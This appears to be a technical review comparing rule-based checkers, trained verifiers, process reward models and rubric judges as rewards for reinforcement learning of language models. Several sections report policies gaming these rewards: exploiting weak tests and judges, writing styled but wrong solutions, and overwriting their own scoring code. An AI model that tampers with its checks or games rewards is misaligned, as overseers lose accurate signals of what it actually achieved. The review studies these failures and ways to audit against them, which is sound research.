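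The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the other group. On held-out problems, where both groups were scored with the extra tests, they finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The share of their rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although for one of them a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected.

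The weak tests therefore inflated the reward, but the policies did not learn to exploit them. The untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on nine of the eleven most persistent sources of false positives. At the largest of these sources, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The policies probably did not learn to exploit the tests because a wrong program that passes on one task does not help on the next, whereas listing the labels worked every time in the train puzzles.

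Training still pushed the models somewhat towards wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs those tests reject. But the extra tests also reject some correct programs, and of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, Zhang confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The study covers short programs and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may find shortcuts that work across tasks.

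A policy that can alter its own checker can earn reward without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies could overwrite the code that scored them, and two of eight models learned to do so. Models can also learn to tamper from imitation training. When six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, two began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. In a different experiment, Phi-4-mini by the end tampered in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

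### Whether verifiable rewards can be gamed

Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper that calls exact matching unhackable. These claims are reasonable for the compiler, proof checker or matcher alone. None of the training runs in Gupta and Joshi's table of outcomes shows a policy exploiting a proof checker, or an unaltered answer matcher with a correct key.

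But a reward also depends on the tests or formal statement that someone has to write, and on the policy being unable to change the checking code. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, including empty statements that any proof satisfies. On tasks where a model acts through software tools and a script grades the result, 13 leading models exploited the grader in 0% to 22.3% of cases. The policy also exploited the train puzzles, even though they had a deterministic checker and correct labels. Rules therefore resist gaming only if they check the property the developer wants, which is the validity condition described earlier.

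### Exploitation of trained evaluators

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer's reasoning, so it can give partial credit for a solution that goes wrong late, unlike a rule that checks only the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) used the product of these step scores as the whole reward. The reward rose rapidly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat, and the policy wrote neatly structured solutions that contained basic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% in the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

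*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies with GRPO against two process reward models. With one, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the other, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then rephrased the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 in training and fell to 0.472 after rephrasing, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but it doesn't show an improvement in skill, since almost none of the answers were correct. The policies had little chance of earning reward by solving these problems, which probably made exploitation more likely.

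A policy can still exploit an evaluator that has the answer key, though less easily. *From Accuracy to Robustness* applied a rule first and sent only the answers the rule rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Fine-tuning this verifier on labelled answers raised its precision on those rejections from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but made it a worse reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training reward diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, the reference evaluator, near step 450. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% when the verifier was not fine-tuned. The best checkpoint's score also doesn't show how far the policy declined afterwards.

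The fine-tuned verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A verifier that gives its verdict directly showed no exploitation when used as the reward, and it was also more robust to adversarial answers on fixed tests. These results are useful for choosing a verifier, but they are too little evidence to conclude that direct verdicts are safe in general.

Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers trained a policy on MATH ten times against the same yes-or-no judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into outputs with no solution. A developer who ran this setup once would have had about an even chance of seeing no problem. Another judge wrongly rewarded a certain kind of opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to a single stock phrase.

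Rewarding good intermediate behaviour can lead a policy to overuse that behaviour at the expense of the final result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video over many turns, with one reward for the finished result and another for the quality of each turn. After update 30, the per-turn reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell. The policy overused the behaviours that earned high per-turn rewards and ran out of turns, so 44.1% of its attempts ended unfinished, compared with 0.3% when it was rewarded only for the result.

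### A theory of accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, set out when exploitation grows. They assume a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. The reward rises while correctness falls whenever

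$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p \quad\text{and}\quad \dot p > 0$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the three kinds of answer are related in the model's parameters. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, $q$ grows when

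$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because errors that are already common contribute more to the update. If the first term is −0.2 and the squared distance is 1, accepted errors die out when they start below 20% of accepted answers and take over when they start above it. The real threshold moves because the directions change during training. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose when errors began at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

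In the language-model experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace six digits according to a table, producing twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The verifier then accepted about 56% of wrong answers and all the right ones, so its Youden index was 0.44. Within 20 rounds of GRPO, the model had almost stopped giving correct answers, whereas under the theory of random errors, errors at that rate would only slow learning, not reverse it.

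| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The last three rows come from a correction that uses *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The algorithm estimates the update direction that makes the audited errors more likely, removes the part that would also change the acceptance rate, and subtracts the rest from the GRPO update. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, reducing errors without lowering the acceptance rate must increase correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers averaged 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler version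 that skips the removal step reached similar final accuracy but improved more slowly.

These results come from an easy task that the model could already partly do, after researchers had taught it the shortcut. The audits were always right, and each accepted answer was equally likely to be audited. In practice, auditors make mistakes and may miss a whole class of errors.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no amount of data from the verifier alone can show whether it accepts wrong answers. Two worlds can have the same verifier even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both, so a monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish them. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A developer who reads a sample of rollouts has such knowledge and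 may notice that an answer lists labels where it should state a rule.

### Testing the scorer before training

Developers can look for a checker's false positives before training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated answers with known verdicts and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers and stricter ones. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong requests to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring mathematics answers reached an average reward of 0.967 against the faulty checker, but only 15.4% of its answers were correct. Ray planted the faults and chose the test cases, so these rates are weak evidence about real checkers, but developers can use the method to find which repair matters most. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer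 cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

Stricter checkers can fail to parse more answers. Ray found that Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of them partial answers that a stricter reading would reject, while a checker built on SymPy accepted none. But the SymPy checker could parse only 76 of 100 test answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A checker for tool requests accepted none of 80 wrong ones because it couldn't parse any of them. Zero false positives therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of answers the checker could parse.

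For unit tests, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where weak tests accepted programs that the extra tests rejected. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on clean tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. This audit worked because the policy's errors didn't change much during training, but it could not have found an error that the untrained model never made in 16 attempts.

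### Checking during training

A developer can catch such habits by having a stronger evaluator score a sample of the policy's own rollouts throughout training, but it is difficult to find one that is strong enough. In a side experiment, Zhang asked language models to tell correct programs from wrong ones that the scorer had accepted, without running them. On programs by small policies, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own programs, they scored only 62% and 64%, where chance is 50%. They did no better on each other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from models judging their own work. The comparison is exploratory and covers two models on one benchmark, but it suggests that auditing a strong policy may require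 more thorough tests or human reviewers instead of another language model.

Developers can also limit when a fallible evaluator affects the reward. *VeriGate* uses the process reward model only when the rule rejects every answer in a group, a case in which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. In its experiments, the process score and correctness then rose together. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reduced the weight of the turn-by-turn reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of four task types, the policy then matched one trained on results alone (0.568 against 0.559), and on the fourth it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050. The early guidance helped, and withdrawing it removed the policy's incentive to keep raising the judge's score. How often a run needs the trusted check depends on how damaging the flaw is, as with Egashira and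 colleagues' planted errors.

A judge can also be retrained on the outputs that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that in the ten-seed experiment, retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search for weaknesses still found outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The original judge's collapses and the retrained judge's successes each occurred with only one pairing of policy and judge, so a developer who changes the policy or the judge has to test again.

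## Training runs that compare rules with trained evaluators

The most direct way to compare two scorers is to train a policy with each, using the same starting checkpoint, problems, algorithm and settings. Testing both policies on problems that neither saw in training then shows which is better.

Even if two runs differ only in whether a rule or a reward model scores the answers, the resulting policies can differ for reasons other than the scorer's accuracy. The policy samples answers at random, so runs with identical settings give somewhat different results, and measuring this variation takes repeated runs with different random seeds. The final test also needs a grader, and if that grader resembles one of the scorers, it may favour the policy trained with that scorer. In methods that compare a group of answers to the same prompt, a group has no effect on the update if all its answers get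 the same score. This happens less often with a reward model's graded scores than with a rule's right-or-wrong marks, whether or not the graded scores are accurate.

### Numerical answers and mathematical objects

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three scorers on two datasets by training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps, sampling 32 answers to each problem. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems that mostly have numerical answers. The Principia Collection is their own set of synthetic problems, whose answers are mathematical objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. The scorers were Math-Verify, the 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI that they prompted to compare each answer with the answer key.

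The table gives each policy's percentage scores on PrincipiaBench (problems with mathematical objects as answers, taken from four existing sources), GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2024. The last column averages eight tests, including these three.

| Training data | Scorer | PrincipiaBench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 11.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
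| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1 | 44.6 | 23.0 | 28.7 |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 25.8 | 45.7 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4 | 46.1 | 24.2 | 30.5 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.9 | 32.3 | 5.5 | 16.3 |
| Principia | general-verifier | 8.3 | 31.1 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 31.8 |

The best and worst scorers are less than two points apart on average on DeepScaleR but 22 points apart on Principia, where the small verifier did more harm than the rule. If this verifier had made random errors at the rate measured against human annotators, learning should have slowed but not reversed. The policy got worse instead, which suggests that it learned to trigger systematic false positives, although the scores alone don't prove this.

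OpenAI's o3 graded the final PrincipiaBench answers, and because it is also a language model, it might have favoured answers that a language model had rewarded. But the same gap appears on AIME, where every answer is a whole number and the choice of grader should hardly matter. AIME scores fell for the policies trained on Principia with the two weaker scorers and rose by ten points for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

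GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on this dataset because the answer keys came from its own majority votes, so the problems are ones it tends to answer consistently. Another strong verifier might have worked somewhat less well as the reward, but this advantage can't explain why training with the rule made the policy worse at AIME.

A developer who can choose the training problems could instead use ones with numerical answers. Aggarwal and colleagues generated such problems on the same subjects, and the policy trained on them averaged 31.2, compared with 31.8 for the policy trained on the original problems. On PrincipiaBench itself the gap was larger, 27.3 against 29.7. A multiple-choice version gave only 25.2. So training on mathematical objects required the strong verifier, but most of the improvement was possible without such training. The best result, 33.2, came from averaging the parameters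 of the policy trained on objects and the one trained on numbers.

### CompassVerifier against Math-Verify

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Open-S1, a math dataset. They removed every problem with a whole-number answer to make checking harder, then ran GRPO for two passes through the data with eight answers per problem. The scorers were Math-Verify, two general Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter verifier from Tencent, and two sizes of their own CompassVerifier. The table shows the average percentage score over 32 attempts at each test problem.

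| Scorer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Math-Verify | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Tencent verifier, 7 billion | 80.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

Every run trained with a model-based verifier scored at least 17 points higher on MATH-500 than the run trained with the rule-based Math-Verify. Math-Verify also graded the final test, so any bias in the grading would have favoured the run trained with it. Liu and colleagues write that CompassVerifier made training converge faster, but they give no step counts to show how much faster.

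The verifiers differed much less as rewards than in their accuracy on fixed answers. On the paper's test of hard cases, Qwen2.5-32B judged 63.8% of answers correctly and the smaller CompassVerifier 87.5%, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.6 to 1.9 points apart. That is less than one AIME problem, which is worth 3.3 points when researchers test on the year's two 15-problem exams together, as they usually do. The gap was probably small because the fixed test contains only answers on which other judges had disagreed, while most rollouts are easier to judge.

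The rule's 63.1% on MATH-500 looks low compared with other results. Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a rule and reached 82.3%, but they first trained the model to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, because starting directly from the base model often made training unstable. They also used the verl library's matcher, which had rejected about half as many right answers as Math-Verify in their tests, on problems whose answers it could check. The untrained model scored 67.5% in their evaluation and 34.1% in the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that prompts and answer formats account for much of the scores Liu and colleagues reported. The 17-point gap therefore applies to one rule, with an unprepared base model, on problems chosen to be hard for rules. A better rule, or a policy that already presents its answers neatly, would probably narrow it.

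### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

A developer can combine a rule with a verifier, as *TinyV* does by sending only the rule's rejections to a small verifier. This recovers some of the rule's false negatives, but it keeps all of the rule's false positives and adds the verifier's own.

The arithmetic shows when this trade pays. Suppose the rule accepts no wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho$ of the right ones, so that its Youden index is $1-\rho$. Let the verifier recover a share $a$ of those rejected right answers and wrongly accept a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The combined index is

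$$J = 1 - \rho + \rho a - b$$

so the verifier helps only if $b$ is smaller than $\rho a$. A rule that rejects 10% of right answers leaves little to recover. If the verifier recovers half of them, it may accept at most 5% of wrong answers before it does more harm than good, and many general language models accept far more than that. If the rule rejects 60% of right answers, the limit rises to 30%. The same small verifier can therefore lower the quality of the reward on competition answers and raise it on answers in awkward notation.

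Adding a trained verifier to a rule has produced modest gains in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy in *TinyV* scored 51.8 with the rule alone and 54.5 when the verifier corrected the rule's false negatives. The rule-only run also learned more slowly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used the same arrangement, and Gupta and Joshi report that the rule alone finished lower there too, although the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version of the verifier.

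### Ranking answers within the rule's verdicts

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, keeps the rule's verdict and uses a scalar reward model to rank the answers that received the same verdict. For each answer, let $z$ be its reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest score among answers with the same verdict becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

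where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for problems that a rule checks easily and 0.1 for others. Suppose the rule accepts two answers, which the reward model scores 6 and 2, and rejects three, which it scores 5, 3 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the accepted answers earn 1.05 and 0.95 and the rejected ones 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The rejected answer with a score of 5 can't overtake the accepted one with a score of 2.

This protection does not hold when the rule rejects every answer in a group. The rewards still range from −0.05 to 0.05, and GRPO scales up that narrow spread by dividing by the standard deviation. With half of the answers at each end, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as for a group that the rule splits evenly. The reward model therefore completely controls the update on problems the policy never solves. Tao and colleagues consider this a benefit, since such groups otherwise contribute nothing.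 Their tests partly support this view. When they graded only the rejected answers and gave all accepted answers the same reward, the policy reached 61.4% on tests that a rule can grade, close to the full method's 62.0%. On a set of 250 problems that are hard to verify, it reached 68.4%, compared with 73.2% for the full method.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the rule could check and, separately, on 2,000 that they classed as hard to verify. For comparison, they used the rule alone, the 7-billion-parameter reward model alone, general-verifier, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted as a verifier. In the table, "easy tests" is the average of four mathematics tests that a rule graded, and "hard tests" is the average of two that GPT-4o graded against the answer key.

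| Scorer | Easy data, easy tests | Easy data, hard tests | Hard data, easy tests | Hard data, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| general-verifier | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

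HERO has the highest score in every column. Using the rule or a model-based verifier made almost no difference when the training data and the tests were both easy to check, as in the DeepScaleR runs. Training with the rule failed on the hard-to-check data, and the resulting policy scored slightly lower on the easy-to-check tests than it had before training.

But the choice of problems mattered as much as the choice of scorer. The policy trained on easy data with the plain rule scored 57.1 on the hard tests, slightly above the policy trained on hard data with HERO (56.5). Part of the reason may be how the researchers selected the hard data. They had a model answer each problem and put the problems whose answers failed the rule's check into the hard set. An answer can fail because it is wrong or because the rule doesn't recognize it as correct, so the hard set probably contains many problems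 that are simply difficult. The hard set was also bound to suit the rule badly, because the same rule was used to select it.

After training on easy data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly beat the rule only on the hard tests. A language model graded those tests, and a policy trained with one language model as the scorer may have learned a style that another accepts more readily. One of the two tests has only 250 problems, with one sampled answer each, so a difference of several points can also arise by chance. HERO's lead over the rule on that test is larger, at 12 points.

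Tao and colleagues tried simply adding the reward model's score to the rule's verdict. The three weightings they tested scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the easy tests, about the same as the rule alone. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one also made little difference, raising the score on the easy tests from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowering it on the 250 hard problems from 73.2 to 71.4.

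HERO's second component multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that prompt are more spread out. Tao and colleagues report that this raised the score on the 250 hard problems by 3.8 points. But the usual GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, so multiplying them all by the same weight doesn't change the advantages. Either their software left out this division or the 3.8 points are mostly variation between runs.

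When the reward model was the only reward signal, training collapsed on the hard data, which the rule couldn't check. Average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within about 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from around 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The reward model's respectable scores on hard data in the table must therefore come from a checkpoint before the collapse. A developer without labelled test problems would not have known when to stop. On easy data, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

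### Partial credit from a rule

HERO adds a trained model's judgement and also replaces a right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, isolate the second change by comparing three rule-based rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and searching again if necessary. They used GRPO on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, sampling five answers to each question.

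The strictest reward gives 1 only if the answer matches the answer key exactly, apart from trivial differences. The second is the F1 score for word overlap with the key. The third is the same score with a floor, so an answer with no overlap still earns 0.1 if its format is valid.

Suppose the key is "New York City", two of the five answers are "New York", and the other three name unrelated places. None matches exactly, so the strict reward gives every answer 0 and the group has no effect on training. Under the overlap reward, "New York" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.22 for the two "New York" answers and −0.82 for the others. Groups with no exact match are common when the policy is weak. The untrained model averaged 9.2% exact matches across seven tests. If it had that chance on every question, 62% of groups of five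 would contain no match.

Jayadas and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and tested every checkpoint on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. At the same training length, the strict reward gave the worst policy of the three for every seed, even when judged by exact match. The best policy reached 35.2%. They had no separate validation set and chose each run's best checkpoint on the same tests they report, which inflates all the scores slightly. But they did this for all three rewards, and the order of the results was the same each time.

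The finding may not apply to larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment with search agents of 3 billion parameters or more in which a plain overlap reward did worse than exact match. The policy stopped giving a final answer, and the overlap reward did better than exact match only after the researchers added a penalty on the policy's actions. In another comparison, at 7 billion parameters, the overlap reward did better. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that neither size nor the format floor explains when policies stop answering, and they do not identify the cause.

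Overlap also rewards wrong answers that share most of their words with the key, as in the earlier example about quantum physics, though this experiment doesn't test that weakness. It matters little when the answers are names and dates, but it would matter when they are statements. A graded rule takes less compute than a trained evaluator, but it is a suitable replacement only where partial overlap means the answer is partly right.

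### A judge without the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a judge that never sees the answer key can train a policy as well as the key itself. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters from their own company, FuturixAI, reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. They put the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results, which removes any preference for the first option. They then adjust the probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers rated 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

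The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 problems from the MATH training set. Each run lasted 100 steps with eight answers per problem, and the final test was graded against answer keys. The policy's score on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the answer key. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs was −1.8 to +1.5 points. A control run that rewarded answers at random gained 0.65 points, which was not significant. This control matters because random rewards had raised another Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points.

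Although the judge had no answer key, it is about 15 times as large as the policy, and a recent model of that size can probably solve most MATH problems itself. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can stand in for a key on problems that are easy for it. It doesn't show whether this extends to questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones where developers most need a judge.

In the second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor kept only the 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. Training with the judge's reward alone raised the score to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. A uniform overestimate would cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, so any harm must come from the judge rating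 right and wrong answers too similarly or in the wrong order.

They also used the judge to give partial credit. The judge estimates where a solution's first error occurs, and a solution with a wrong final answer gets a reward of half the fraction of its steps that come before that error. If the first error is at step 7 of 10, the reward is 0.3. An answer that matches the answer key gets 1. Combining the answer key with partial credit gave 75.7%, the highest score on the hard problems.

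None of these differences on the hard problems is reliable. The researchers tested one checkpoint twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%, because their software doesn't produce identical outputs each time. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the judge and the key. They also found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge, but they trained for only 100 steps. In the studies where policies exploited a verifier, the training reward often began to diverge from the stronger evaluator's score only after 250 to 450 steps.

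### Seeds and policies

Jayadas and colleagues ran training three times for each setting. Aggarwal and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Agnihotri and Kapoor report a single result for each setting. Several of them average over many sampled answers per test problem, and Agnihotri and Kapoor add confidence intervals. These steps help show how reliable the tests of a finished policy are, but not how much the policy would change if it were trained again.

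The planted-error experiments by Plesner and colleagues give a rough idea of that variation, with 95% intervals of mostly plus or minus two to four points. By that standard, single runs can't establish differences of two or three points, which include the spread among scorers on DeepScaleR, the gap between CompassVerifier and general Qwen models, and probably *TinyV*'s gain. The gaps of 15 points or more between a weak and a strong scorer on mathematical objects, and between Math-Verify and any verifier on Open-S1, are too large to dismiss this way.

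Small errors in the published tables add to the uncertainty. In their main results, Aggarwal and colleagues give the policy trained on DeepScaleR an average of 29.0, which combines seven of the rule-trained policy's scores with one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Tao and colleagues trained one policy with the reward model on hard data and another on mixed data, and report identical scores for both on all four easy tests, which is very unlikely for two separate runs.

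Nearly all the policies in these comparisons are Qwen models. The exception is OctoThinker-8B, derived from Llama, which Tao and colleagues trained with the same scorers. After training on easy data, HERO scored 40.1 on the easy tests, compared with 37.6 for the rule and 38.1 for the reward model. After training on hard data, the scores were 41.0, 34.6 and 35.4. As with Qwen, HERO scored highest, and its advantage was larger on the data that the rule checks badly. Unlike the Qwen policies, OctoThinker gained more from HERO on hard data than on easy data. On one of the hard tests, the rule scored higher than HERO after training on easy data, 31.6 to 28.4. Aggarwal and colleagues trained another OctoThinker model on Principia with the strong verifier and raised its PrincipiaBench score from 3.8 to 19.1, but they compared the three scorers only on Qwen3-4B-Base.

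## Small against large evaluators in checking stated criteria

When a task has a rubric instead of an answer key, the judge returns a separate verdict on every criterion for every sampled answer. One training run on health questions in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* scored about 96,000 answers against rubrics averaging eleven or more criteria, which took over a million verdicts. This volume makes a small judge attractive, and it may also be adequate, because checking one criterion, such as whether an answer advises an emergency call, is easier than deciding whether the whole answer is good. Several studies report that a small judge matches a large one, but the definition of a match varies between them, and the small judges often differ from the large ones in more than size.

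### From verdicts to a reward

Under the HealthBench convention described earlier, the reward is the total weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total of the positive weights. The chest-pain rubric has weights of 5 for advising an emergency call, 2 for asking about duration and −3 for naming a drug dose. If four of a group of eight answers advise the call and none of the eight asks about duration or names a dose, the correct reward is 5/7, or 0.71, for those four and 0 for the others, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 respectively.

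Two faulty judges each get 8 of the 24 verdicts wrong. The uniform judge wrongly marks the duration criterion as met in all eight answers. The uneven judge marks the emergency advice as missing from two answers that contain it and as present in two that don't. It also wrongly marks those four answers as asking about duration. The table shows each answer's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

| Answers | Correct judge | Uniform judge | Uneven judge |
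|---|---|---|---|
| Two that advise the call | 0.71 (+1.00) | 1.00 (+1.00) | 0.71 (+0.56) |
| Two more that advise the call | 0.71 (+1.00) | 1.00 (+1.00) | 0.29 (−0.56) |
| Two that don't | 0 (−1.00) | 0.29 (−1.00) | 1.00 (+1.30) |
| Two more that don't | 0 (−1.00) | 0.29 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.30) |

Both judges agree with the correct verdicts 67% of the time. The uniform judge adds 2/7 to every reward, but GRPO removes this when it subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages are correct. The uneven judge gives the largest advantage to two answers that never mention an emergency call. Under this judge, answers that advise the call and answers that don't both have an average advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing about the most important criterion.

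The uniform judge's mistake is harmless only if the answers don't differ on the duration criterion. If one answer did ask about duration, it would earn no more than the others, so the policy would never learn to ask.

Agreement figures also weight all criteria equally, unlike the reward. In this rubric, a wrong verdict on the emergency call moves the reward by 0.71, and one on duration moves it by 0.29. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives both the weights and the comparison within groups as reasons not to expect F1 to predict how well a judge will train a policy.

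Judges with similar agreement can also err in opposite directions. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 100 rubric verdicts. Qwen3-235B agreed with 83% of the labels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 81%. Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 criteria and wrongly rejected one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. When used as a reward, a lenient judge stops distinguishing between answers once the policy is good enough that they all pass, and a strict judge can't distinguish between them while the policy is so weak that they all fail. The annotators saw the judges' verdicts and reasoning before choosing their labels, so the labels are not fully independent of the judges.

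### Three ways to get a verdict from a small model

A small model may hold the information needed for a verdict but be unable to write the verdict reliably. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model received a question, one answer and one criterion, and the researchers extracted its verdict in three ways.

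The usual method is a *generated verdict*, in which the model writes 1 or 0 in a box and a program reads it. The program can't use output in any other format.

The *Yes/No probability* requires no writing. The prompt ends just before the model would answer, and the researchers read off the probabilities that the next token is "Yes" or "No". The judge's score for the criterion is

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

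If the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "No" as its first word, the score is 0.75, even though it would begin with some other word 60% of the time.

A *probe* bypasses the model's output altogether. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers take the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt and train a small linear classifier on it:

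$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot h + b)}}$$

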